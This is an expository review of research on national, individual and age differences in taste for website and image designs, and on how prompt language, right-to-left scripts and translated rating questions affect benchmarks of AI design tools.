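Wang and colleagues examined 313 posters from three annual psychology conferences in the United States, all in English and with the same size limit. Posters about a single study were similar in length, averaging 936 words when their authors worked in East Asia and 924 when they worked in North America. Among posters covering more than one study, the East Asian average was 1,187 words and the North American average was 902. Authors with East Asian names at North American universities were in between, at 1,062. This suggests that people learn how much to include from those around them, although only 91 of the posters covered more than one study.

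*A Case for Design Localization* (Nordhoff, August and colleagues, 2018) used a much broader sample of 80,901 screenshots of the most visited websites in 44 countries, about 2,000 per country. The researchers scored complexity and colourfulness with the models from the 2013 study. Average complexity ranged only from 4.12 in Ireland to 4.87 in Russia, and average colourfulness from 2.78 in the Netherlands to 3.28 in China. The researchers could barely see a difference between typical screenshots from the countries at each extreme. Some individual features differed more. Chinese sites scored 43% higher than Chilean ones on a measure of the amount of text, and colours were 37% more saturated on Brazilian sites than on South Korean ones.

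Nordhoff and colleagues report a gap of 4.8 standard deviations in complexity between Russian and Irish sites. The gap is this large because they compared averages of 100 randomly chosen sites, and such averages vary only about a tenth as much as single sites do. For single sites, the gap was 0.47 standard deviations. If the scores follow bell curves, a random Russian site would be more complex than a random Irish one about 63% of the time.

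The study also found no differences between countries in the design of global websites such as Google and YouTube, but its definition of a global site almost guaranteed this result. A site qualified only if its average rank was so high that it must have been in the top 2,000 in at least 36 of the 44 countries, so the researchers were comparing nearly the same list of sites in each country. Global sites made up about 41% of the top 100 in an average country, from 15% in Russia to 56% in the Netherlands. People in most countries therefore regularly see many of the same pages, which may bring their tastes closer together.

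Comparing the sites with the earlier ratings shows that a country's popular websites are a poor guide to what its people prefer. The two seem to match in Chile, where people preferred a complexity of 4.56 and popular sites averaged 4.55. But Russian volunteers preferred the least complex pages of any country, while popular Russian sites were the most complex.

The exact match for Chile may be a coincidence, because the scores from the two studies may not be fully comparable. Chinese sites had the highest average colourfulness of the 44 countries, at 3.28, but this was still below the lowest preferred level in the earlier study, 3.6. Either popular sites everywhere are much less colourful than people would like, or the scores shifted between the studies. The contrast for Russia is more reliable because it depends on the order of the countries rather than the exact scores.

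Russian designers may be following local habits that users don't share, or the Russians who volunteered for an English-language test may have unusual tastes. Either way, researchers cannot learn what Russian users like by treating popular Russian websites as examples of good design.

In *Cultural congruence of Websites*, Vyncke, Van Hove and Brengman analysed 61 national websites of Honda Cars and found that they largely fitted the cultures of their target countries. The study did not test which version car buyers preferred, so it is evidence only about Honda's sites.

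### Testing the contrast between East and West

Many of these studies start from a theory about two styles of thinking. *Culture and Attention*, a review of this research, contrasts analytic thinking, which focuses on the main object in a scene, with holistic thinking, which takes in objects together with their surroundings. According to the theory, the analytic style dominates in Western Europe and North America, and the holistic style in China, Korea and Japan. If this also applies to websites, East Asians should find dense pages easier to use and perhaps more attractive.

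Wang and colleagues tested both ideas by having 36 European Canadian and 32 East Asian students at a Canadian university search for pictures on mock web pages. On long pages, the East Asian students took 10.9 seconds on average and the European Canadians took 12.6. On short pages, the East Asian students were slightly slower, at 8.1 seconds against 7.2, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

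The same students then judged two pairs of pages. Both groups found a short mock page more attractive than a long one. The European Canadians found a simple university home page more attractive than a moderately complex one, while the East Asians preferred the complex one. That result supports the contrast, but it comes from a single pair of pages, and the students had just spent the session searching through long pages.

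*Do Cross-Cultural Differences in Visual Attention Patterns Affect Search Efficiency on Websites?* (Baughan, Oliveira and colleagues, 2021) found nearly the opposite for speed. In the study, 84 Americans and 65 Japanese people searched for items on six real websites, shown in their own language. On the most complex sites, the Japanese participants took 18.6 seconds and the Americans 6.1. Baughan and colleagues suggest that Japanese users take in the whole page before they start to search, which would still fit the theory of holistic thinking. But a theory that can explain both faster and slower searches is of little use for predicting which pages people will find easier. The comparison may also have favoured the Americans, because both of the most complex sites belonged to American companies and the Japanese participants saw them in translation.

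Search speed is a poor measure of visual taste. In an experiment with 165 people, *Keep it Simple* (Baughan, August and colleagues, 2020) found that people searched most efficiently on simple websites even if they preferred the look of complex ones.

The ratings from the 43-country study are a more direct test, and they offer little support for a simple divide. Baughan, Oliveira and colleagues looked up the study's figures for preferred complexity and found 4.15 for Japan and 4.08 for the United States. This gap of 0.07 points is tiny compared with the gap of more than two points between Russia and Chile. None of the four countries with the highest preferred complexity is in Asia.

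Preferred colourfulness doesn't divide neatly by region either. When Reinecke and Gajos ranked the countries, Japan fell between the Netherlands and Australia, China between Greece and Romania, and Malaysia between Chile and Macedonia. European countries alone covered the full range, from 3.6 to 7.6. In the experiments by Lee and colleagues, Japan and South Korea had similar preferences, but the European countries and the United States did not form a separate group.

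East Asians may still share a taste that these scores miss. The complexity score combines text, images and colour, so a page full of small headlines can get the same score as one full of pictures. Nordhoff and colleagues found that popular sites in China, Japan and South Korea have a lot of text and muted colours, which suggests a regional style. But the 43-country study did not include South Korea, and none of these studies had large samples of East Asians and Westerners choose between pages that differed only in how much text they had.

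"Asian" and "Western" are poor categories for a benchmark. A Western group could combine Finns, who like muted pages, with Macedonians, who like very colourful ones, and the group's average preference might suit neither.

### Interfaces adapted to a user's background

If people from different countries want different designs, adapting an interface to its user should make it more appealing and perhaps easier to use. Reinecke and Bernstein tested this in *Improving Performance, Perceived Usability, and Aesthetics with Culturally Adaptive User Interfaces* (2011) with MOCCA, an online to-do list. Users enter where they have lived and for how long, and the program then assembles a layout from interchangeable parts.

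MOCCA relies on scores that the researcher Geert Hofstede gave to countries on five cultural dimensions. One of them, power distance, describes how readily people accept an unequal distribution of power. A user's score on each dimension is an average, weighted by time:

user's score = sum of (country's score × share of life spent there).

China scores 80 for power distance. Someone who has spent 20 years there and 5 years in a country with a score of 40 would get 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 40 = 72, which is above the world average of 55. For a user with a high score, MOCCA shows menus without nested levels, represents tasks as icons and keeps all the buttons visible. Other dimensions determine the number and strength of the colours, the amount of information on the screen and the kind of help offered. These rules come from earlier research on culture and design, and some relate only indirectly to visual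 taste.

Reinecke and Bernstein recruited 41 people of 25 nationalities, all living in Switzerland. Each person completed three tasks with a personalised version of MOCCA and three equivalent tasks with the version it would give an American. Both versions were in English, the order varied, and the researchers did not tell participants which version was personalised. Participants worked 22% faster with the personalised version, with fewer clicks and errors, and most preferred it. In earlier tests, MOCCA's layouts had matched users' own preferences 61% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random layouts.

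The speed result is limited evidence for cultural adaptation because the personalised versions were compared only with the American version. The American version kept projects inside categories and showed task details only after a click. Many of the personalised versions displayed more at once, which could save time for users from any country. A stronger test would also give each person a version designed for somebody with a different background. If people worked just as fast with that version, the improvement would have come from a better layout rather than a match with their culture.

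## How national differences compare with individual ones

Adapting a design to a user's nationality helps only if people from the same country share much of their taste. Two people with the same nationality and training can still choose different screens, so any difference between countries has to be compared with the ordinary disagreement within them.

### How much trained designers disagree

*DesignPref* (Peng, Bigham and Wu, 2025) measured this disagreement for AI-generated mobile app screens. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro together produced four screens for each of 100 descriptions, giving six pairs per description and 600 in all. Twenty designers, each with at least a year of professional experience, judged every pair.

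On average, two designers chose the same screen 62.4% of the time, which gives a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.248. A panel that split 15 to 5 on every pair of screens would agree about this much. In the actual votes, the designers split 10–10 or 11–9 on 106 of the 600 pairs. Random votes would have produced nearly three times as many splits that close.

Some of the disagreement comes from close calls. The designers could not declare a tie, and in three-quarters of their judgements they rated the winner "better" rather than "much better". Agreement also varied by kind of screen. Two designers agreed 72% of the time about forms, but only 54% to 57% of the time about login screens, camera screens, media players and pages of legal terms.

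Thirteen of the designers explained their choices on the 106 closest pairs. Some wanted calm layouts with a short list of options, while others preferred denser screens that showed more at once. They also disagreed about light versus dark themes, and about large photographs versus plain text. Designers within this one small panel differed over dense pages, although popular accounts treat a liking for them as a trait of whole regions.

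Carelessness can't explain all of the disagreement among designers. A model that Peng and colleagues trained on one designer's choices predicted that designer's other choices better than a model trained on the whole panel's choices, even though the panel model had 20 times as much data. That could happen only if designers had consistent tastes of their own.

*Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (Peng, Bigham and Wu, 2026) also reports 20 participants judging 600 pairs of generated mobile screens. Its agreement figures match the earlier ones to three decimal places, so it almost certainly uses the same judgements and is not a second confirmation. However, it describes the raters differently, as ranging from students who had completed one introductory course in interface design to people whose jobs involved design. Differences in experience may therefore explain part of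 the disagreement.

In the later paper, Peng and colleagues checked whether tastes are stable by scoring each participant's written reasons on four dimensions, then comparing the scores from one half of the app descriptions with those from the other half. The typical correlation between the two halves was 0.92 for readability versus visual polish, 0.84 for simple versus complete screens, 0.68 for the use of images, and 0.53 for light versus dark themes. These figures describe people's explanations of their choices, which may be more consistent than the choices.

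The four preferences also did not always go together. Two participants who both leaned towards images and visual polish disagreed about whether a screen should be simple or complete, which makes it harder to sort people into a few cultural types. Both papers report the raters' design experience but not their nationality, so the data can't separate disagreement between countries from disagreement within them.

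### What a rater's profile predicts

Several collections of photographs and paintings record both who gave each rating and some facts about that person. Pakdamansavoji and Fadaeinejad (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Fidelity*, used three of them to test how much those facts reveal. They treated each rating as the image's average plus a departure from it:

rating = image's average rating + rater's departure.

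If the crowd gives a photograph a 6 and one rater gives it a 4, that rater's departure is −2. The researchers tried to predict these departures for people the statistical model had never seen, using only their profiles. They also tried using a person's average departure on half of the images to predict that person's departures on the other half.

| Dataset | Material | Where the rater is from | Variance explained by full profile | Variance explained by own other ratings |
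|---|---|---|---|---|
| PARA | photographs | not recorded | −1.5% | 18% |
| EVA | photographs | region | −3.4% | 31% |
| LAPIS | paintings | nationality | −0.9% | 19% |

A score of 100% would mean perfect prediction, and 0% would mean doing no better than guessing the same value for everybody. The profiles scored below zero because the model had learned patterns among the first raters that did not hold for new ones. Single facts about a rater did little better. The most useful was interest in art on LAPIS, which scored 1.8%, and that figure is slightly inflated because the researchers chose the best attribute after seeing the scores.

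This result is weaker evidence against national taste than it looks, because the test gave each person a single predicted departure from the crowd's average for all images. It could therefore detect only whether some people give higher or lower ratings overall. Suppose group A rates every colourful page 7 and every plain page 5, and an equally large group B does the reverse. The crowd's average is then 6 for every page, and each group departs from it by +1 on one kind of page and −1 on the other. If there are as many colourful pages as plain ones, both groups have an average departure of zero, and the test would find no difference between them even though they disagree about every page.

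Consistent harshness does not affect the ranking in a benchmark based on pairwise comparisons, because a rater who takes two points off every design still picks the same winner. Much of the 18% to 31% in the table may reflect generosity rather than taste, and that part would not affect such a ranking either.

In a more direct comparison, Pakdamansavoji and Fadaeinejad split each LAPIS painting's raters into two random halves and checked whether the gaps between nationalities' average ratings were similar in both. After they subtracted each pair of nationalities' average gap across paintings, to remove differences in general harshness, the gaps in the two halves did not match. The data therefore show no sign that particular nationalities favoured particular paintings. But each painting had only about 23 raters, and a national group could consist of four people, two in each half, so the check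 could easily miss a moderate difference.

Higashi (2026), in *The shape of individual differences in judgment*, studied image preferences directly by estimating each person's taste from a few dozen ratings and then predicting that person's ratings of other images. On LAPIS, people differed mainly in how much they liked abstract art compared with figurative art. About 28% of raters leaned the opposite way from the overall preference, but they were one end of a continuous range, not a separate group. The estimated tastes contained almost no information about a rater's age, sex or interest in art. Higashi did not check this for nationality on LAPIS.

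Most disagreement between raters seems to remain even when nearly all of them come from two countries, which suggests that nationality is not its main cause. In *XPASS-Vis* (2026), 67% of the 129 raters were Japanese and 32% Chinese, and few had any formal training in art or design. The expected correlation between two people's ratings was 0.24 for art, 0.23 for landscapes and 0.19 for fashion. In LAPIS, whose raters had 42 nationalities, the equivalent figure for paintings was 0.19. The comparison is rough because the two projects used different rating scales and only some of the same paintings.

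In Higashi's analysis of the same two groups, however, learning each person's taste improved the correlation between predicted and actual ratings by 0.123 for the LAPIS raters but by only 0.028 for the mostly Japanese and Chinese raters. The second group therefore seems to have had fewer systematic differences in taste, even though its raw agreement was also low. Culture is one possible reason, but Higashi points out that the groups also differed in recruitment, age and rating scale, and a comparison of two groups cannot separate these possible causes.

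For AI-generated images, the best evidence comes from Maerten, Verwiebe and colleagues (2026), in *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste*. They collected about 70,000 ratings from roughly 200 people, with 15 people rating each image, and trained a model to predict individual ratings from inputs that included age, gender, nationality and other demographic details. The hardest test used pairs of images on which users had made opposite choices, so a model that ignored the user could only be right half the time. The new model was right 61% of the time for users it had seen in training, but only 55% of the time for new users, even when given their profiles and 15 of their own ratings. Nationality was therefore far from enough to identify a person's taste.

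### Which groups differ most

Raters can also be grouped by traits such as age, political affiliation and ethnicity, but the largest comparison of such groupings concerns text rather than designs. HUMAINE, a study of chatbots in the United States and the United Kingdom by Petrova and colleagues, found that age shifted a model's rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political affiliation and 1.3 for ethnicity. These figures measure the distance from the overall ranking, so two groups on opposite sides of it can be further apart.

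Each participant chose a topic, sent the same messages to two unnamed chatbots for at least three turns, and then picked a winner or declared a tie. The statistical model gives each chatbot a general strength and adjusts it for the rater's age group, ethnicity and politics. It doesn't adjust for country, so it gives no average shift for country to compare with the shifts for those three traits.

One chatbot's rankings suggest that age may matter more than country. Magistral Medium ranked second among younger British participants and tenth among older ones, compared with first and fifth in the United States. The age groups therefore differed by eight places in Britain and four in the United States, while the countries differed by one place among younger participants and five among older ones. The researchers picked this model to illustrate the effect of age, so it probably exaggerates that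 effect.

Noise is unlikely to explain why the rankings differed more by age than by ethnicity or politics. The researchers collected a similar number of comparisons for every group, between 1,848 and 2,636, so chance should have shifted the ranks by about the same amount in each case. A difference in topics is harder to rule out. If older people asked more about health and younger people more about technology, their rankings could differ even if both groups judged the same answers alike.

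*Creativity Benchmark* (Bhat, Browne and Bingemann, 2025) does compare countries, again using text. The researchers asked 678 people, most of them in advertising and marketing, to judge short campaign ideas and insights for 100 brands. Seven industry bodies invited the participants through newsletters and forums. Strategists and planners were the largest group, most participants were in mid-career, and men cast nearly two-thirds of the votes. The prompts and ratings were mainly in English.

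Australian and British participants tended to favour DeepSeek Chat, while Americans favoured OpenAI's o3, which ranked lower in the other two countries. Age and gender did not reorder the models much, in contrast to HUMAINE. But all 16 models had similar scores. In the form of the Bradley-Terry model that Bhat and colleagues use, the chance that one model beats another depends on the difference d between their scores:

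P(win) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)).

The top model scored 0.18 and the bottom one −0.27, a difference (d) of 0.45, so the best model should beat the worst only 61% of the time. When scores are this close, small samples can easily change the order. If one country cast a third of the 11,012 votes, each model would appear in about 460 of that country's comparisons, and its score would have a margin of error of about ±0.18, or 40% of the gap between the top and bottom models. The different national winners may reflect a real difference in taste, but the scores are too close to establish one.

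Neither study covers how designs look, and both include only mainly English-speaking countries. A gap between Britain and the United States is weak evidence of how much Britain and Japan differ.

Pakdamansavoji and Fadaeinejad found small but repeatable differences between age groups in which photographs they rated higher. The same check found no differences by nationality in ratings of paintings. When Maerten and colleagues used their model to steer an image generator towards the predicted taste of younger users, the pictures became more saturated. This result reflects what the model had learned from its raters' data and was not tested on people, as the follow-up experiment used images tailored to individuals, not age groups. Still, a benchmark that balances countries but recruits only people in their twenties could have an age bias at least as large as the national bias that the balancing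 was meant to remove.

### How a weak group difference moves an average

In Reinecke and Gajos's website ratings, preferred levels of colourfulness differed greatly between countries, yet nationality and the other known facts about raters and pages explained little of the variation in individual ratings. Both can be true because predicting one person's rating is a different task from predicting the average of thousands.

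In a hypothetical example, people in country A choose a colourful design over a plain one 53% of the time, and people in country B do so 47% of the time. Someone who always guessed that a rater would choose their country's favourite would be right 53% of the time, barely better than tossing a coin. With equal numbers of raters from each country, nationality would explain about 0.4% of the variance in choices. A study of individuals could easily miss an effect that small.

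Now suppose 10,000 people from country A each vote once. The colourful design gets about 53% of the votes, with a margin of error of one percentage point, and wins. If the 10,000 voters come from country B, it gets about 47% and loses. On the Elo-like scale that many leaderboards use, it would be 21 points ahead with country A's voters and 21 behind with country B's.

Personal influences on a vote, such as a fondness for green or a bad mood, mostly cancel out across many people, but the national lean does not. If n people each vote once in an even contest, the typical random error in a design's share of the votes is 50/√n percentage points.

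| People voting | Typical random error, in points | National lean, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 3 |
| 25 | 10 | 3 |
| 400 | 2.5 | 3 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 3 |

At 25 voters, the lean is lost in the noise. At 10,000, it is six times the size of the typical error.

Real ratings show the same effect. The expected correlation between two people's ratings on EVA is only 0.22. For averages of k people, a standard formula gives

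reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r),

where r is the correlation for single ratings. With 34 raters per photograph, the result is 0.91. Another 34 people from the same crowd would therefore put the photographs in nearly the same order, even though any two of them would often disagree. This steadiness applies only to that crowd, however.

All this assumes many different raters. Peng and colleagues' 12,000 judgements came from 20 people, so personal tastes were much less likely to cancel out. Suppose individuals' rates of choosing the colourful design vary around their country's average with a standard deviation of 15 points. A panel of 20 would then typically miss the country's average by 15/√20, or 3.4 points, however many pairs each person judged. Who is on the panel can therefore shift the result as much as a national lean of 3 points. With 8,000 people, the same variation would typically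 shift the average by less than 0.2 points, far less than the national lean.

In the material studied so far, personal taste matters much more than nationality for predicting what one user will like. But when tools are ranked from thousands of votes, even a small difference between countries can affect the ranking if the tools' scores are close and the voters' mix of countries differs from that of the target population. The 3-point lean above is only an illustration, and the studies of generated designs and images described here do not measure the real figure.

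### Why nationality is a poor guide to one person's taste

The ecological fallacy is using a group's average to describe one of its members. In the invented example, 47% of people in country A do not choose their country's favourite. If one person from each country judges the two designs, they make the same choice about half the time. They differ in the way the national averages suggest 28% of the time, and in the opposite way 22% of the time.

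*The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023) tests this problem on people who label toxic text. The researchers took a model that learned each person's labelling habits and added components for that person's social and demographic groups. The additions did not significantly improve its predictions. Labelling toxic text has nothing to do with visual taste, but the result resembles those for photographs and paintings.

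A table of results by country can present individual tastes as national differences, especially when a country has few raters. In LAPIS, Tunisia and Turkey had one rater each. When Pakdamansavoji and Fadaeinejad compared the ratings of simulated viewers with those of the real people, the errors for these two nationalities were the largest. They were in opposite directions and 0.50 apart on a scale from 0 to 1. Among the seven nationalities with at least 20 raters, the errors spanned only 0.06.

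A design panel with one member from each of ten countries may be good at finding mistakes, since a Turkish designer, for example, may notice a wrong date format or badly translated Turkish text. But the panel's votes on style still show only the preferences of ten individuals.

Asking individual users which designs they prefer is a better way to tailor a product to them. Peng and colleagues (2026) developed a method that shows a new user eight pairs of screens and finds earlier participants who made similar choices. It then uses those participants' judgements to choose among new designs. In a test with 12 new users, participants preferred the resulting screens to those made from general design guidelines and to those made from their own written descriptions of their preferences.

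The gain from personal tailoring can also be modest. In Maerten and colleagues' follow-up experiment, six people compared images that the system had optimised for their own taste with images optimised for the other five. The images tailored to them scored 1,065 points and the others 1,038, which corresponds to the tailored images winning about 54% of comparisons. The original images scored 1,016, so much of the improvement also appealed to people it wasn't meant for.

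## How the language of briefs, pages and questions matters

Language can change a ranking even if every rater has the same taste. A tool may build a worse page from a Turkish brief than from an English one, garble the Arabic on a button, or lose votes because translation slightly changed the question raters were asked. If raters who can't read Arabic vote for the page with the garbled button, the evaluation has failed as well as the tool, and the ranking will hide the fault.

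### The same brief in another language

Most of the evidence on prompt language comes from pictures, not web pages. For *Where Culture Fades*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 7,932 web images for 15 language groups, including Arabic, Thai, Polish and Korean. Each image has one caption that names only the object, such as a silver milk jug, and another that adds a culture, as in "an Italian architecture". The researchers translated the captions into each group's language and used some of them as prompts for image generators. Two AI models then classified each generated picture, without seeing the prompt, as belonging to one of the 15 groups or as "unrecognisable".

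With plain captions, six existing generators produced pictures that the AI models assigned to the right group only 9% to 25% of the time. Random guessing among the groups would be right about 7% of the time. Shi and colleagues tested two generators with and without the culture named, and naming it raised the rate of correct assignments from 23% to 44% for AltDiffusion and from 22% to 36% for PEA-Diffusion.

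Shi and colleagues argue that generators have cultural knowledge that a plain prompt fails to bring out. In PEA-Diffusion, they found a small set of neurons that responded strongly when a prompt named a culture. Switching these neurons off cut the score from 36% to 8%, while switching off the same number of random neurons lowered it only to 33%. Amplifying the culture-responsive neurons raised the score for plain captions from 22% to 34%.

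The low scores for plain captions probably exaggerate the problem. A plain metal box is a correct response to a Dutch request for a metal box, but the test counts it as a failure unless it looks Dutch. None of the 15 groups is English-speaking, so the scores also can't show whether the pictures that failed look American or neutral. Stable Diffusion XL, which had the lowest score, was trained mainly on English captions and may have misunderstood many of the prompts.

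Still, the results suggest that writing a brief in Turkish does not reliably specify a Turkish audience. A restaurant's page might have fluent Turkish text beside a photograph of a dining room that could be anywhere. Stating that the restaurant is in Izmir would probably help, but the Turkish brief would then contain information that the English original lacked. A benchmark that compares the two should add a location to both.

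Fewer tests cover websites. *WebMMU* (2025) includes 436 page sketches that AI models had to turn into working code, 180 of them in English and the rest in Spanish, German and French. The main results for this task combine the four languages, so they don't show whether the pages were worse in any of them. In a separate task, models edited the code of existing pages. The best models performed about equally well in all four languages, while smaller models varied more.

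*WebMMU* gives separate scores for each language on questions about website screenshots, but these are hard to interpret. On questions that needed several steps of reasoning, OpenAI's o1 was right 68% of the time in English and 46% in German, whereas Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better in Spanish (62%) than in English (48%). Each language had its own websites and questions, so some sets may have been easier. All four languages also use the Latin alphabet, and the models are old. *Large Language Models for Code Generation from Multilingual Prompts* (Afrin, Midolo and colleagues, 2026) covers more recent code generation, but it examines the quality of general code, not the look of web pages.

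There appears to be no published test in which several tools build sites from the same briefs in many languages and native speakers compare the results, so it is unclear whether a tool that does best on English briefs also does best on Arabic or Thai ones.

### What translation leaves in a brief

UI-Bench's briefs are all in English, and a translated brief would still describe the same business, type of page and visitor action. A translator can put "subscribe to our newsletter" into Portuguese, but a small shop in Brazil might prefer a button that opens a WhatsApp chat. A translated checkout form may ask for a first name, a last name and a ZIP code in a country where people write the family name first and rarely use postal codes.

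Names cause similar problems. VectorPilot, the fictional programming tool in one of UI-Bench's briefs, could keep its name in Japan, where many technology companies use Latin letters. A family bakery named "Rosie's" would seem more foreign, and a Japanese designer might reasonably give it an English or French look. If Japanese raters then preferred a Western-looking page, their votes would partly reflect the name in the brief.

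Translated briefs are still useful because they keep the task constant, which makes it easier to see whether a tool works well in another language. Briefs written by local authors are better for finding out which tool would serve local businesses. But if a tool does worse on them, the cause could be the language, the type of business or the type of page.

### Scripts, line breaks and fonts

An English brief can ask for an Arabic website, so the language of the page needs to be tested separately from the language of the brief. Languages such as Arabic, Hebrew, Persian and Urdu are written from right to left, and whether the layout is mirrored to match depends on the page's code. The code can place an element on the left or at the "start" of the line, which the browser interprets as left for English and right for Arabic. Pages that use "start" and "end" mostly mirror automatically.

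Many pages don't adapt their layout to right-to-left languages. Yadav (2026), in *Runtime BiDi Structural Verification Catches Right-to-Left Layout Defects*, counted 644 fixed left or right settings for spacing, borders and position in the main stylesheet of Bootstrap, a popular library of ready-made page parts, and only 6 that adapt to the reading direction. Bootstrap supplies a second, mirrored stylesheet for right-to-left languages. If a developer or an AI tool loads the wrong one, the text may be in Arabic while menus and margins stay where they would be in English.

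Text also changes length in translation, so a compact design that wins in English could break in German. IBM's *Text translation design* recommends 100% to 200% extra space for English text of up to 10 characters, but only 30% for text of more than 70. An 8-character button label such as "Book now" should therefore have room for 16 to 24 characters. A slide from W3C (2005), the body that sets web standards, shows a form in which the German word *Benutzeroberfläche* ("user interface") is too long for its column and pushes the menu beside it out of place. In Malay, the label on the same form wraps into a tall, narrow block.

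Browsers need different rules to break lines in different scripts, as W3C's *Approaches to line breaking* explains:

- **Thai** has no spaces between words, but lines should still break between words, so most software looks the words up in a dictionary.
- **Japanese** lines can usually break after any character, but certain punctuation marks can't begin a line. In a headline, designers may prefer to keep words whole.
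- **Korean** has spaces, and the author can choose whether lines break only at spaces or also inside words.
- **German** has long compound words. A browser will apply German hyphenation only if the page's code identifies the text as German.

Chinese, Japanese and Korean can also run vertically, with each new line to the left of the last. Traditional Mongolian runs vertically too, but its new lines go to the right. Most Chinese and Japanese web pages are horizontal, so a tool that never produces vertical text is not making an error. But a designer might want vertical text for a poster or a traditional inn's home page, and an English brief is unlikely to ask for it.

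Fonts are another limit because each one covers only certain characters. When a character is missing, the browser takes it from another font or shows an empty box. A typeface chosen for an English page may have no Thai characters, so Thai visitors would see a default font and lose much of the page's style.

Arabic letters also join their neighbours, as W3C notes, so the letter spacing that designers often add to English headings would separate letters that should be joined. Anand's *CSS Text Test* checks that browsers ignore this spacing in Arabic. Browsers can't correct the spacing in posters and other images, because the generator draws those letters itself.

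*When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026) studies charts with labels in Urdu, Arabic, Persian and Hebrew. All four languages run from right to left, but Hebrew letters don't join, so the study uses Hebrew as a control. A fault that also appears in Hebrew probably comes from the direction or layout of the text, while one that appears only in the other three languages may come from the joining of letters.

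### How well current models handle other scripts

The most detailed measurements concern text in posters. *MULTITEXTEDIT* (2026) took 300 poster templates from Canva, an online design service, and translated their text into 11 languages besides English. It then tested twelve image-editing systems on changes such as replacing a word or moving a line of text. The instructions were always in English, so only the language on the poster varied. An AI model scored the results from 0 to 5 on five criteria.

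| Language on the poster | Average score | Loss in script accuracy compared with English | Loss in layout preservation compared with English |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2.98 | – | – |
| Dutch | 2.80 | 0.33 | 0.06 |
| Spanish | 2.80 | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| Chinese | 2.68 | 0.39 | 0.17 |
| Bengali | 2.29 | 1.17 | 0.24 |
| Arabic | 2.20 | 1.26 | 0.34 |
| Hebrew | 2.13 | 1.55 | 0.32 |

Script accuracy measures whether the characters, accents and writing direction are correct, and layout preservation measures whether the rest of the poster is unchanged. In Hebrew, the systems lost nearly five times as much on script as on layout, so a poster could look fine to someone who didn't know the language but still be wrong. Leaving out one small mark can change a word's meaning, as when the Vietnamese word *mẹ* ("mother") loses the dot under its vowel and becomes *me* ("tamarind").

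These averages include several weak or old systems. The best system, Google's Nano Banana 2, scored 4.10 in English and 4.00 in the other languages, while GPT-image-1.5 scored 4.05 and 3.53. Two tools that are almost equal in English can therefore be about half a point apart in other languages, which an English-only benchmark would miss. The scores seem fairly trustworthy, since the AI judge agreed well with native speakers on a sample of 240 images. Agreement was 0.76 overall and at least 0.67 in every language, on a scale like that of Krippendorff's alpha.

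*MULTITEXTEDIT* doesn't test whether a system can compose an Arabic poster, because the templates kept their original layout and only the text changed. It would miss the kind of fault a user reported on OpenAI's community forum, in a post titled *systematic RTL layout issue in Arabic image/document generation*. According to the user, the model wrote correct Arabic but arranged the document from left to right, with section 1 on the left instead of the right. This is one person's report, so it doesn't show how common the fault is.

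Other tests leave out right-to-left text. *GlyphPrinter* (2026), a method for drawing accurate text in images, comes with a test in English, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, French, Vietnamese and Thai.

For web pages, Yadav developed an automatic check that displays the same component in both directions and compares

distance from the left edge in English = distance from the right edge in Arabic.

An icon 16 pixels from the left of its box in an English layout should be 16 pixels from the right in an Arabic one. The check reports any difference of more than 2 pixels. A second check looks for faults such as Arabic text aligned to the left. Together, they caught 13 of 14 real faults that Yadav reconstructed from the histories of two component libraries, with no false alarms on the corrected versions. Axe-core, a standard accessibility checker, found none of six other faults that Yadav had planted.

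The components in this study come from established libraries, so the results don't show how often AI tools make such errors. Yadav writes that no public benchmark of mirroring faults exists. The checks could help build one for generated sites, but only on pages that contain real Arabic or Hebrew, because the second check ignores elements without right-to-left text.

### An English booking page in Arabic

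Suppose a hotel asks an AI tool for an Arabic version of its English booking page. Some parts of the screen should change sides and others should not, so reversing the whole screen would be wrong. The table is based on two sets of guidelines for interface designers, Wikimedia's *Bidirectionality* and Google's Material Design.

| Part of the page | What the Arabic version should do |
|---|---|
| Menu and form labels | Start at the right |
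| Booking steps 1, 2 and 3 | Run from right to left |
| Back arrow | Point right |
| Checkbox | Sit to the right of its text |
| Phone number | Keep its digits and country code in the same order |
| Email address | Stay left to right |
| Clock and calendar icons | Stay the same |
| Play button and timeline of the hotel's video | Stay the same |
| Photograph of the hotel | Stay the same, with its caption aligned to the right |

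Guidelines for right-to-left interfaces sometimes conflict. Material Design advises against mirroring the magnifying glass on a search button, because most people everywhere hold one in their right hand. Mozilla's *RTL Guidelines* list the same icon among those to mirror, though also to make it look right-handed. A benchmark should not penalise a tool for either version.

A rater who can't read Arabic could notice some faults, such as a label overlapping a box or a photograph flipped so that the hotel's sign reads backwards. The same rater would probably miss several more serious ones:

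- The main button might say *kitab*, a book that one reads, instead of *ihjiz*, "reserve".
- The letters of a word might be in reverse order or fail to join.
- The cancellation terms might be fluent Arabic about something else.
- An English phrase inside an Arabic sentence might split across two lines in the wrong order.

Such a rater may also penalise a page for being right. To someone used to English sites, a back arrow that points right looks like a mistake, and a page that keeps the English layout looks familiar. Suppose page A is correct and page B is prettier but has a meaningless button. If 90% of raters can't read Arabic and 40% of them choose A, while 95% of the Arabic readers choose A, its share of the votes is

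0.9 × 40% + 0.1 × 95% = 45.5%.

Page B wins, although nearly everyone who could use the page prefers A.

Even Arabic readers may miss faults if they see only a screenshot. *All Green, Still Broken* (2026) describes six faults that affected users of a web application serving several countries. Some such faults came from parts of the application that people in its main market never reach. The hotel's home page might be perfect while the error message for a mistyped phone number is still in English. To find that message, a rater has to go through the booking as an Arabic-speaking customer would.

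### Translating the question

Raters may disagree about a page because they understood the question differently. English speakers often praise a web page as "clean", usually meaning uncluttered. The literal German translation, *sauber*, can suggest neat workmanship, while *aufgeräumt* ("tidied up") is closer to the English sense. A crowded page with perfect alignment could be *sauber* without being *aufgeräumt*. "Professional" is also ambiguous, since a French *site professionnel* may be a site for business customers, whatever its quality.

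Translators can reduce the problem by describing what they mean. "Which page has less clutter?" is easier to translate than "Which page is cleaner?" But a narrower question may no longer measure what the benchmark was designed to measure. A general question such as "Which would you rather use?" avoids most design vocabulary, but each rater then has to decide what matters.

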